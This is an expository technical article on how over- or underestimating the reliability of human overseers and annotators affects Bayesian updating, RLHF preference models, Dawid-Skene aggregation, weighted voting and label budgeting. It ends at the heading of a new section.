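# The Costs of Overestimating and Underestimating a Human Overseer's Reliability

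## What it means to misjudge an overseer's reliability

Many AI systems learn from human judgement. People label images, say which of two chatbot answers is better, correct a robot's movements or order it to stop, and a learning algorithm treats their actions as evidence about the right answer or the right goal. These people are called overseers, and those who label items or compare outputs are also called annotators. Overseers make mistakes, so how much weight their evidence should get depends on their reliability, meaning the probability that their judgement is right by the standard the system should serve. Usually nobody knows that probability, so developers assume a value, sometimes openly and sometimes by leaving a term out of an equation. They overestimate an overseer's reliability if the value is too high and underestimate it if the value is too low.

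### One reviewer, two assumptions

Suppose a system has to choose between answers A and B, and its own evidence gives A a probability of 0.7. A reviewer looks at the question and says B. Write $q$ for the probability that the reviewer names the right answer, whichever answer that is. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(B \mid \text{reviewer says } B) = \frac{0.3\,q}{0.3\,q + 0.7\,(1-q)}.$$

If the system assumes the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the probability of B is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, and the system should switch to B. If it assumes 60%, the probability of B is 0.18/0.46, or 0.39, and the system should stay with A. The question, the reviewer and the answer are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the system's assumption about the reviewer's accuracy.

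The system starts with odds of 3 to 7 in favor of B. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), while one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. The break-even point is a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, as often as the system expects to be right alone.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use this calculation to combine an image classifier's probabilities with one person's label. In one example, the person says "dog" and the classifier gives "bear" a probability of 0.78. The combination still favours bear, the correct answer, at 0.74. Their preferred version replaces the single number $q$ with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label for each true class, because someone might be good at recognising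 bears and poor at recognising dogs. Both versions assume that, for a given true class, the person's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two datasets, but when a blurry photograph leads both to the same wrong label, the formula counts that shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Writing reliability down

For labels, the simplest measure is accuracy:

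$$q = P(\text{label} = \text{correct label}).$$

With two options, many papers use the flip rate instead, the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the correct one:

$$\varepsilon = P(\text{label} \neq \text{correct label}) = 1 - q.$$

A higher flip rate means a less reliable overseer, so a developer who overestimates the flip rate underestimates the overseer's reliability. Some methods estimate accuracy from the labels alone, and the best known is the Dawid–Skene model.

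Preferences need something more, because some comparisons are harder than others. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring A depend on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, developers fit these scores to human comparisons. The result is a reward model, which scores new outputs and so steers the training. To allow for better and worse judges, researchers multiply the scores by a rationality coefficient, $\beta$:

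$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses between outputs at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the better output. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the scale below zero, to a person who tends to pick the worse option. Some papers put the coefficient in the denominator, so a larger value means a less reliable person. Below, a higher $\beta$ always means a more reliable one.

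A flip rate and a rationality coefficient describe different patterns of error, even when the overall number of errors is the same. Someone with a flip rate of 10% gets one comparison in ten wrong however obvious it is, whereas someone with $\beta = 2$ errs about 12% of the time when the scores differ by one point and less than once in ten thousand when they differ by five. The second person's errors are mostly on close comparisons, where errors usually matter less. Some systems combine the two ideas. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fits a Bradley–Terry model but also assumes a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Since half of all random answers to a two-way question are right, the assumed error rate is at least 5%, even for the easiest comparison.

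A developer who takes the labels at face value is also making an assumption about reliability, and an extreme one. Setting $q = 1$ in the one-reviewer formula gives B a probability of 1, however strong the system's evidence for A (short of certainty). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat noiseless labels as a special case of the general choice model. They also point out that the standard formula without a coefficient implicitly sets $\beta$ to 1. This is a strange default because the meaning of "1" depends on the scale of the scores. If every score is doubled and $\beta$ is halved, every predicted choice stays the same. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues say that estimating $\beta$ requires calibration against a known reward.

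The other common defaults aren't neutral either. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share one choice mechanism, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention and consistency. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, criticizes testing such methods only on a simulated teacher who never errs. Its own simulated teachers can have a finite $\beta$, a flip rate, or a tendency to remember mostly the end of a clip.

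### What the estimate is for

In the one-reviewer case, the system used its reliability estimate to interpret feedback it already had, but the estimate also affects how much feedback it collects and from whom. If the system assumes reviewers are right 90% of the time, one vote for B is enough to change its answer. If it assumes they are right 60% of the time and err independently, two votes for B still leave A very slightly ahead, and a third changes the answer. It would take a lead of six votes from these reviewers to match the evidence from a single 90% reviewer. So the system stops asking too early if it overestimates reliability, and collects labels it doesn't need if it underestimates it.

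The choice of question depends on the estimate too. Liu and colleagues show that a comparison carries little information when its outcome is nearly certain in advance, and they describe methods that use an estimate of each annotator's $\beta$ to choose the comparison and the annotator together. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) separates the two roles of $\beta$, which are interpreting answers and choosing questions. In its example, a robot can ask a person either to demonstrate a task or to compare two attempts at it. If the person is bad at demonstrating but the robot assumes otherwise, it draws the wrong lesson from the demonstrations and keeps requesting them when comparisons would work better.

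Then there is the question of whether to obey. Here the overseer has made a decision, and the system must either let it stand or act on its own estimate. Letting it stand is deference. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, have a nice pair of cases: a self-driving car should yield when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but it should not yield when a child switches on manual mode by accident. They define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects from its own choice:

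$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{human's order})\,].$$

A robot that always obeys has $\Delta = 0$ by definition. Whether a less obedient robot does better or worse depends partly on how well it has judged the human's reliability.

According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the best rule for a plain classification task is to hand the decision to the human when the human's chance of being right on this case exceeds the model's confidence in its top answer. The 70% break-even point discussed earlier is an example of this rule. The rule is hard to apply because it requires the overseer's chance of being right on the specific case, and their average accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to that.

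In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people and an AI model checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. By majority vote, the people were right on 80.6% of them, while the AI was right on 87.7%. The people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, scoring 71.3% to its 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, so a designer who never consulted them because of their lower average would miss that gain. But the people's accuracy on those sentences was also below their own average. A designer who assumed they were 80.6% accurate everywhere would rely on them too often, sending them every sentence on which the AI was less than about 81% confident. The mixed system beat the AI alone only for cut-offs below 0.74.

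### Slips, blind spots and honest disagreement

A reliability figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the overseer makes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research and psychology to distinguish random errors from systematic ones. In one of its examples, an annotator makes a random error, perhaps from tiredness, by marking "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. In another, an annotator without medical knowledge makes a systematic error by rejecting, both times, the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Difficulty can produce either kind of error, since an ambiguous item may scatter people's answers or push everyone the same way.

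The difference between random and systematic error matters because more labels reduce only random error. Suppose five reviewers are each 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding thousands of reviewers who make the same errors wouldn't change that.

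Systematic errors can also pass for preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off. An algorithm that assumes the person's errors are random wrongly infers from this consistent behaviour that the distant reward cannot be worth much more to them than the near one.

Two annotators can disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either making a mistake. Each may answer consistently but draw the line in a different place. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls it variation when labels differ for valid reasons and error when the reasons are invalid. Its annotators explained each label and later judged whether the explanations held up. Chew and colleagues reanalysed those data with two definitions of a mistake. The typical chance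 of error was about 18% when they counted any departure from the consensus, and about 7% when they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected. The second definition can miss errors, since people can stand by a bad answer. But both figures come from the same people and the same labels, so most of the gap is due to the definition rather than the annotators' care or skill.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Yet the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or combine several annotators' labels into one. Developers will underestimate the annotators if they treat all disagreement as noise. If they treat one annotator's taste as the truth for everyone, they in effect overestimate how well that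 annotator's choices predict what other people want.

### When equal mistakes cost different amounts

Statisticians describe the price of a wrong estimate with a loss function. The most common one, squared error, charges as much for guessing too high as for guessing too low. Plenty of real costs are lopsided, and *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) gives flood forecasting as a case where a low guess is worse. It uses a formula known as linex loss, in which $u$ is the estimate minus the truth:

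$$L(u) = e^{cu} - cu - 1.$$

With $c = 1$, an estimate one unit too high gives a loss of 0.72, and an estimate one unit too low gives a loss of 0.37. With $c = -1$, the two losses swap. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) applies this asymmetry to floods. Preparing for high water often costs much less than recovering from it, so the best forecast to act on can be one deliberately biased upwards.

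Costs are asymmetric when two mistakes of equal size cause unequal losses. The one-reviewer case happens to have this property. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time on its own, the reviewer is right 75% of the time, and the system misjudges the reviewer's accuracy by 15 points. If it assumes 90%, it follows the reviewer, which is the correct policy, so it loses nothing. If it assumes 60%, it keeps its own answer and loses five points of accuracy. That loss is its regret, the value lost by acting on what it believed instead of on the truth. If the reviewer is instead right 65% of the time and the system is off by ten points, overestimating the reviewer at 75% loses five points of accuracy, while underestimating at 55% loses nothing.

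Those figures treat all wrong answers as equally bad. If wrongly acting on B did four times the harm of wrongly acting on A, the system should choose B only when the probability of B is above 0.8, and even the 90% reviewer would raise that probability to just 0.79.

Counting only decisions also leaves out how accurate the system's probabilities are. When the 75% reviewer says B, the correct probability for B is 0.56. A system that assumes the reviewer is 90% reliable assigns B 0.79, and one that assumes 60% assigns it 0.39. Such probabilities are commonly scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Averaged over everything the reviewer might say, the overestimate adds about twice as much to the penalty as the underestimate (0.085 against 0.043), even though it caused no extra wrong decisions. The inflated confidence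 is harmless if the system only has to pick an answer, but if the system also uses the probability to decide whether to ask a second reviewer, it may not ask.

A cautious designer might compare worst cases instead of averages. Suppose the system is 70% accurate and the reviewer's accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Always following the reviewer would lose at most 20 points of accuracy compared with using the system's own answers, while always ignoring them could lose as many as 30 compared with following them. But the reviewer might also have a blind spot, a class of questions on which they are nearly always wrong. Following them on those questions could lose almost 70 points, which would make ignoring them the option with the smaller worst-case loss.

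## Theory of combining labels from annotators of uncertain accuracy

When several annotators label the same items, the pattern of agreement among them gives evidence of who is accurate, even if nobody knows a single right answer. A system with only one reviewer lacks this evidence and has to take the reviewer's accuracy on trust. The theory of combining labels is old and, within its assumptions, fairly complete. For small groups, one can calculate exactly the loss from misjudging an annotator's accuracy.

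### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from medical records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response isn't available. Their model gives each annotator $m$ a confusion matrix with entries

$$h_m(k,c) = P(\text{annotator } m \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true label is } c).$$

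For a yes/no question, two numbers describe an annotator's accuracy: how often they say yes when the truth is yes, and how often they say no when the truth is no. A simpler version, the "one-coin" model, uses a single accuracy $p_m$ for both. The model also includes the share $\pi_c$ of items in each class, and it makes one strong assumption, that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label.

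Dawid and Skene knew neither the true labels nor the annotators' confusion matrices, so they estimated both with an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM). EM starts with a guess at the labels, estimates the matrices from it by counting, uses the matrices to re-estimate the labels, and repeats. A common starting guess is the majority vote. If two of three annotators say yes, the item starts out as two-thirds likely to be a yes.

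The expectation step treats the current matrices as correct and computes the probability of each true label for each item $j$:

$$T_j(c) \propto \pi_c \prod_m h_m(\text{label}_{mj},\, c).$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with one factor per annotator. The maximization step then treats those probabilities as correct and recounts each annotator's errors:

$$h_m(k,c) = \frac{\sum_{j:\ \text{label}_{mj}=k} T_j(c)}{\sum_j T_j(c)},$$

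where both sums run over the items that annotator $m$ labelled. An item that is 80% likely to be a yes counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. The same step resets $\pi_c$ to the average of $T_j(c)$. Annotators who side with the emerging consensus gain influence, which shifts the consensus, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

EM, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local peak, with estimates far from the true values, as Li, Yu and Zhou (2013) point out in *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models*. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) uses a better starting point. It computes a first estimate of the matrices by a spectral method and proves that, under mild conditions, a single round of EM from there gets within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error rate.

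It may seem odd that labels alone can show how accurate people are. The information comes from agreement rates. Take a yes/no question and the one-coin model. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which rearranges to

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Two annotators give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three annotators give three equations, and solving them gives

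$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose annotator 1 agrees with each of the other two on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so $2p_1 - 1$ is 0.8 and annotator 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 60% for each of the other two. With more than two possible labels the algebra is harder, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes how the joint statistics of three annotators can determine whole confusion matrices.

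That formula gives only the square of $2p_1 - 1$, so $2p_1 - 1$ could also be −0.8. The agreement rates fit equally well if the accuracies are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and every inferred label is reversed. We can rule this out only by assuming that annotators are mostly better than chance, and starting EM from the majority vote builds in that assumption.

The estimate is also sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 shared items, chance typically shifts an agreement rate by about 1.6 percentage points. If the two weaker annotators agreed on 54% of items instead of 52%, the formula would estimate the expert's accuracy at 0.78.

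### Turning accuracies into votes

Suppose the accuracies are known, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and mistakes are independent. Write each vote $x_i$ as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the true answer as $Y$. The votes then favour yes over no by a factor of

$$\frac{P(x \mid Y=+1)}{P(x \mid Y=-1)} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{x_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with

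$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The answer is more likely to be yes when the sum is positive and no when it is negative. No rule can do better than picking the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so the best rule is to add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. This result is usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, though Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also credit a 1979 proof by Shapley.

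Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two experts, who are each right 90% of the time, and three other members, who are each right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote is right only 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one expert deciding alone. Under the optimal weights, the two experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7%. The group would make the same decisions if each expert had three times the weight of each other member, or more than twenty times.

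Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant never changes the winner, because it can't change the sign of the sum. Misjudging annotators can therefore change the winner only if it changes their weights relative to one another. Scaling all the weights does change the probability that the system gives the winner. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, halving their weights amounts to assuming accuracies of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.55. When all three agree, the system then gives their answer a probability of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.95. Doubling the weights would push the probability above 0.99.

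Overestimating every annotator's weight by the same factor is sure to leave the decision unchanged only when the votes are the sole evidence. If one answer is more common than the other, the optimal rule adds a fixed term, $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the prior probability of yes. A system that was 70% sure of its own answer would likewise add a fixed 0.85 to that answer's side. Doubling the annotators' weights then doubles the votes' total but not the fixed term, so the decision can change.

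### What a wrong weight costs

In the group with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the expert's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each (in natural logarithms). The expert therefore wins every disagreement, and the group is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the system rates the expert at 0.6. All three weights are equal, the majority decides, and the accuracy is

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.792.$$

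Underestimating the expert has cost 10.8 points.

In the next example, three annotators are each 60% accurate. A majority vote is the best rule and is right 64.8% of the time. If the system rates one annotator as 90% accurate, that person outvotes the other two, and the group's accuracy drops to 60%. This overestimate is as large as the underestimate in the first example, but it lowers accuracy by only 4.8 points.

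The losses come in jumps. With two colleagues at 0.6, an annotator decides every vote alone once the system rates that annotator above about 0.69. Rating the true expert at 0.7 instead of 0.9 therefore loses no accuracy, but rating them at 0.68 loses the full 10.8 points. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that this pattern is general. Accuracy falls in steps as the estimate for one annotator moves away from the truth, and it stays flat wherever the error isn't large enough to change the result of any vote.

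Bai and colleagues also conclude that underestimating an annotator is usually less harmful than overestimating them, which seems to contradict the two examples above. Their evidence for this is numerical, from a group with accuracies 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6. The best rule for that group is right 84.5% of the time. Working out the extreme errors for each member, with everyone else rated correctly, gives:

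| True accuracy of the misjudged annotator | Points lost if rated no better than chance | Points lost if rated nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.70 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 24.5 |

Overestimation is worse than underestimation for three of the four annotators, but underestimation is worse for the best one. The system loses an annotator's contribution if it rates them at chance, and everyone else's if it rates them as nearly perfect. Since most members of a group aren't its best, it is fair to say that overestimation is usually worse if the error could fall on anyone. That is poor advice if the system has misjudged the group's only expert.

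### Why logarithmic loss reverses the order

So far only the final answer has counted. Suppose instead that the probabilities matter, and that the logarithmic penalty applies. Take one annotator and two equally likely answers. A system that assumes accuracy $\hat p$ gives the annotator's answer a probability of $\hat p$. If the true accuracy is $p$, the mistake adds an average penalty of

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}.$$

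Overestimating now causes a larger loss than underestimating. Assuming 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 loses 0.31 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), while assuming 0.6 when the truth is 0.9 loses 0.23. Restoring the two 60% colleagues, so that the groups match those in the voting examples, lowers the losses to 0.30 and 0.21 but doesn't change their order.

Overestimating an annotator harms log loss more than accuracy, and underestimating one does the reverse. When the system wrongly promotes a 60% annotator, it replaces a majority that is right 64.8% of the time with one person who is right 60% of the time. This changes 24% of the answers, 14.4% for the worse and 9.6% for the better, so accuracy falls by only 4.8 points. But the annotator is wrong 40% of the time, and in those cases the system has given the true label a probability of only 0.1 when it should have given it 0.4. When the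 system demotes a real expert, it loses many correct answers, but its probabilities stay moderate, so no single mistake adds much log loss. Rating a 90% annotator at chance adds 0.37 nats to the expected log loss, whereas the penalty for overestimating a 60% annotator grows without limit as the assumed accuracy approaches 1.

As with one reviewer, which loss applies depends on whether the system only picks answers or also uses its probabilities, for instance to set how strongly a model learns from each label.

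### Gold questions and small samples

The most direct way to measure annotators' accuracy is to mix in gold questions, whose answers are already known. If an annotator gets $k$ of $m$ right, the obvious estimate is $k/m$, and the obvious weight is $\log(k/(m-k))$. That weight is infinite for anyone with a perfect score. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will get five out of five about one time in three, and would then outvote any number of colleagues whose scores weren't perfect.

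Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, worked out what one can and can't guarantee here. With known accuracies, the group's chance of error is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac12\right) w_i.$$

The bound is loose for small groups (0.62 for annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whose true group error is 0.10), but it shows how error shrinks as good annotators join. When accuracies are estimated, no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. Log-odds weights computed from the estimates give the same guarantee if each annotator answers enough gold questions. The number needed grows as an annotator gets closer to perfect, because estimating their accuracy requires counting rare errors.

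When gold questions are few, Berend and Kontorovich suggest the cruder weight $k/m - \tfrac12$, which works with even one question per annotator. It can never exceed one half, which keeps an annotator with a lucky score from controlling the group, but also prevents the group from making full use of an outstanding expert. For example, five annotators with accuracy 0.6 outvote one with accuracy 0.9 by 0.5 to 0.4, although the log-odds weights narrowly favour the expert. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that with known accuracies this simplification lowers the group's accuracy by at most 6.25 percentage points, a small loss for the protection it gives against lucky scores.

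A third option starts from a prior belief about how accurate annotators tend to be. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the optimal weight is

$$\log\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}.$$

A score of five out of five then gets a weight of log 6, the same as a known accuracy of 0.86. The rule that does best on average therefore rates perfect scorers below their score, because some of them were lucky, and rates those who got everything wrong above theirs, because some were unlucky. In a simulation with five annotators whose accuracies followed that prior, this rule beat the other two throughout, and the plain log-odds weights needed about 60 gold questions per annotator to overtake the crude ones. For a fixed group that Berend and Kontorovich chose to make the crude weights perform badly, the log-odds weights overtook them at about 13.

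Many projects use fewer than 60 gold questions. If an annotator answers eight out of ten correctly, the estimated accuracy is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, so the true accuracy could easily be 0.65 or 0.9. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, account for this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty when choosing whom to hire. In their simulation, with 31 annotators and ten gold questions each, the method picked fewer than ten people and did better than using everyone the budget allowed. When the weights are noisy, adding annotators can make the result worse, because each new annotator's weight may be wrong. The problem is smaller with long-serving annotators, because they have a record of past answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Long-Term Annotators*, trained a small neural network on annotators' past answers to items with known labels, and on average over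 22 datasets it beat 11 other aggregation methods.

Gold questions can mismeasure an annotator's accuracy if their reference answers are wrong. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, warn against treating a senior clinician as error-free. If the senior and a junior are both 90% accurate and err independently, they agree 82% of the time, so the junior appears to be only 82% accurate. Overestimating the senior therefore leads to underestimating the junior. If the junior has learned to make the same mistakes as the senior, the junior's accuracy is overestimated instead and may appear close to perfect.

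### Annotators who are worse than chance

An annotator who is right less than 50% of the time has a negative log-odds weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. An annotator who is right 10% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, provided their accuracy is known. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives an example in which the best rule gets 90% of answers right by ignoring one expert and reversing another's votes.

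Reversing an annotator's labels is risky in practice. Someone with a true accuracy of 0.6 will score four or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time, and a system that treats that score as their true accuracy will turn a helpful vote into a harmful one. Bai and colleagues also object that a malicious annotator who knows about the rule can exploit it by answering correctly, and they recommend giving such people a weight of zero. A weight of zero does modest, predictable harm, while reversing the wrong person can do serious damage, so a system needs a good deal of evidence before it reverses anyone.

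A group that is worse than chance on average is more dangerous. Li, Yu and Zhou show that majority voting improves with every added annotator if their average accuracy stays above 50%, but its error rate approaches 100% if the average stays below. Even honest annotators can form such a group when questions are difficult and have a tempting wrong answer. The Dawid–Skene method doesn't solve this problem, because agreement rates alone can't distinguish a group that is mostly wrong from one that is mostly right. Testing the annotators on gold questions would show which kind of group it is.

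### When shared errors look like accuracy

The results above assume that annotators make mistakes independently, because the Dawid–Skene model can explain agreement only through accuracy. In the earlier example, with an expert at 0.9 and two novices at 0.6, independent errors lead the novices to agree on 52% of items. If the novices had learned from the same misleading instructions, they might agree on 60% instead, while each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the expert on 58%. The formula would then give the expert an accuracy of 0.68 and each novice 0.72. The system therefore underestimates the expert, overestimates both novices, and follows the majority, which is right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone.

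No one can detect the mistake from three annotators' labels alone, because three accuracies can be chosen to fit the three agreement rates exactly. With four or more annotators, the model would usually fit badly, and someone who checked could notice. The same ambiguity affects the agreement figures that developers publish for chatbot preference data, since two annotators who agree may both be right or may share a bias.

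Recent measurements of shared errors come mostly from AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten of them on preference pairs with trusted labels and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

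$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. More accurate annotators are therefore not necessarily more independent. The three models' majority vote was still 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven worth 3.8 independent judges, so independence alone doesn't determine a panel's accuracy.

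*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared ways of combining the votes of another AI panel. On one dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time and a plain majority vote 72.0%. The paper attributes the method's lower accuracy to correlated judges, which distorted the estimated error rates. On another dataset, the method did slightly better, at 89.5% to 88.7%. Human annotators may share fewer errors than language models do, or more if they all follow the same bad guideline, but the same formulas apply to both.

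Dependence between errors can also make a majority more accurate. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, while the other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter therefore has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time, but this majority is right 81% of the time. A unanimous vote is always wrong. For ordinary correlated groups, they advise sorting people into blocs whose members make similar mistakes, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as a single voter. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the blocs first, which amounts to using gold questions to measure shared errors as well as individual ones.

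### Buying too few labels or too many

Developers often set the number of labels per item in advance by guessing how accurate their annotators are. If annotators err independently, a majority vote that is right about 95% of the time requires 3 annotators who are each 90% accurate, 7 at 80%, 15 at 70% or about 65 at 60%. A developer who assumes 80% when the true accuracy is 60% buys 7 labels per item and expects the majority vote to be right 97% of the time, but it is right only 71% of the time. A developer who makes the opposite mistake buys 65 labels per item when 7 would do. This developer spends about nine times as much as necessary but can see the expense, while the first may never learn that more than a quarter of the final labels are wrong.

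Collecting a fixed number of labels per item is wasteful. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability with Crowdsourced Data* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2014) models the chance of a correct label as $1/(1+e^{-ad})$, where $a$ is the annotator's ability and $d$ is the item's easiness. Ability plays much the same role here as the rationality coefficient does for preferences. The paper's simulation had 750 items, a third of them hard, and 24 annotators, 16 of whom were little better than chance on the hard items. After collecting two labels per item, the method repeatedly chose the item with the most uncertain label and sent it to the annotator with the highest estimated ability. It reached almost 100% accuracy with about 3,300 labels, while going through the items in turn with random annotators took about 5,500.

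Zhao and colleagues note that if a system always asks the annotator who looks best, the others are never assessed again. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. An overestimated annotator keeps getting work, and the new labels gradually reveal the mistake, but an underestimated one gets no work, so the low estimate stays. One of the alternatives they test is to pick another annotator at random some of the time, which produces a few poor labels but gives underestimated annotators a chance to be reassessed.

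Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, point out that an annotator with expertise in one domain will look unreliable overall. A single average accuracy underestimates that annotator's reliability within their specialty and overestimates it elsewhere, so the paper's model estimates a separate reliability for each annotator on each item.

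### Keeping a distribution over accuracy

Often a developer knows only a range for an annotator's accuracy. Suppose an agency supplies annotators who, as far as anyone can tell, are equally likely to be careful, with an accuracy of 0.9, or careless, answering at random with an accuracy of 0.5. For a single label, the system loses nothing by using the average accuracy, 0.7. The same is true for several labels on one item if each annotator's quality is independent of the others', which is why the Bayesian gold-question rule above could use one number per person.

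The average fails when one unknown lies behind many labels. Suppose the agency trains all its staff the same way, so that they are either all careful or all random. Ten of them label one item, and the vote is seven to three for yes. Treating these as ten independent labels with an accuracy of 0.7 gives yes a probability of 0.97. But careful annotators rarely split seven to three, and random ones do so often. The split itself is evidence that these annotators are guessing, and it raises the probability of that from 50% to 80%. The correct probability of yes is

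$$\frac{0.9^7 \times 0.1^3 + 0.5^{10}}{0.9^7 \times 0.1^3 + 0.9^3 \times 0.1^7 + 2 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.60.$$

The same thing happens when one person labels many items. If each of 100 labels independently has a 0.7 chance of being correct, the number of correct labels will almost certainly be between 55 and 85. If one annotator who is either careful or random produces all 100, the number will be around 90 or around 50, and hardly ever near 70. A system that assumes an accuracy of 0.7 when it learns from these labels has the right average, but it will be too confident if the annotator is random and will learn too little if the annotator is careful.

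Bai and colleagues prove that if the estimates are right on average, the accuracy a decision maker expects from a weighted vote equals the accuracy they get. But the proof requires each annotator's true accuracy to vary independently of the others', and this assumption fails when they all come from one agency. Even where the theorem holds, knowing an annotator's true accuracy is better than having a correct average. Suppose one annotator is equally likely to be careful, with an accuracy of 0.9, or to answer at random, with an accuracy of 0.5, and has two colleagues at 0.6. Using the average of 0.7, the system follows that annotator and is right 70% of the time. If it knew which kind of annotator it had, it would follow a careful one and ignore a random one, and be right 75% of the time. Five gold questions would provide most of that information, since a perfect score would make the annotator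 about 19 times as likely to be careful as random.

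## Theory of training losses that assume an error rate

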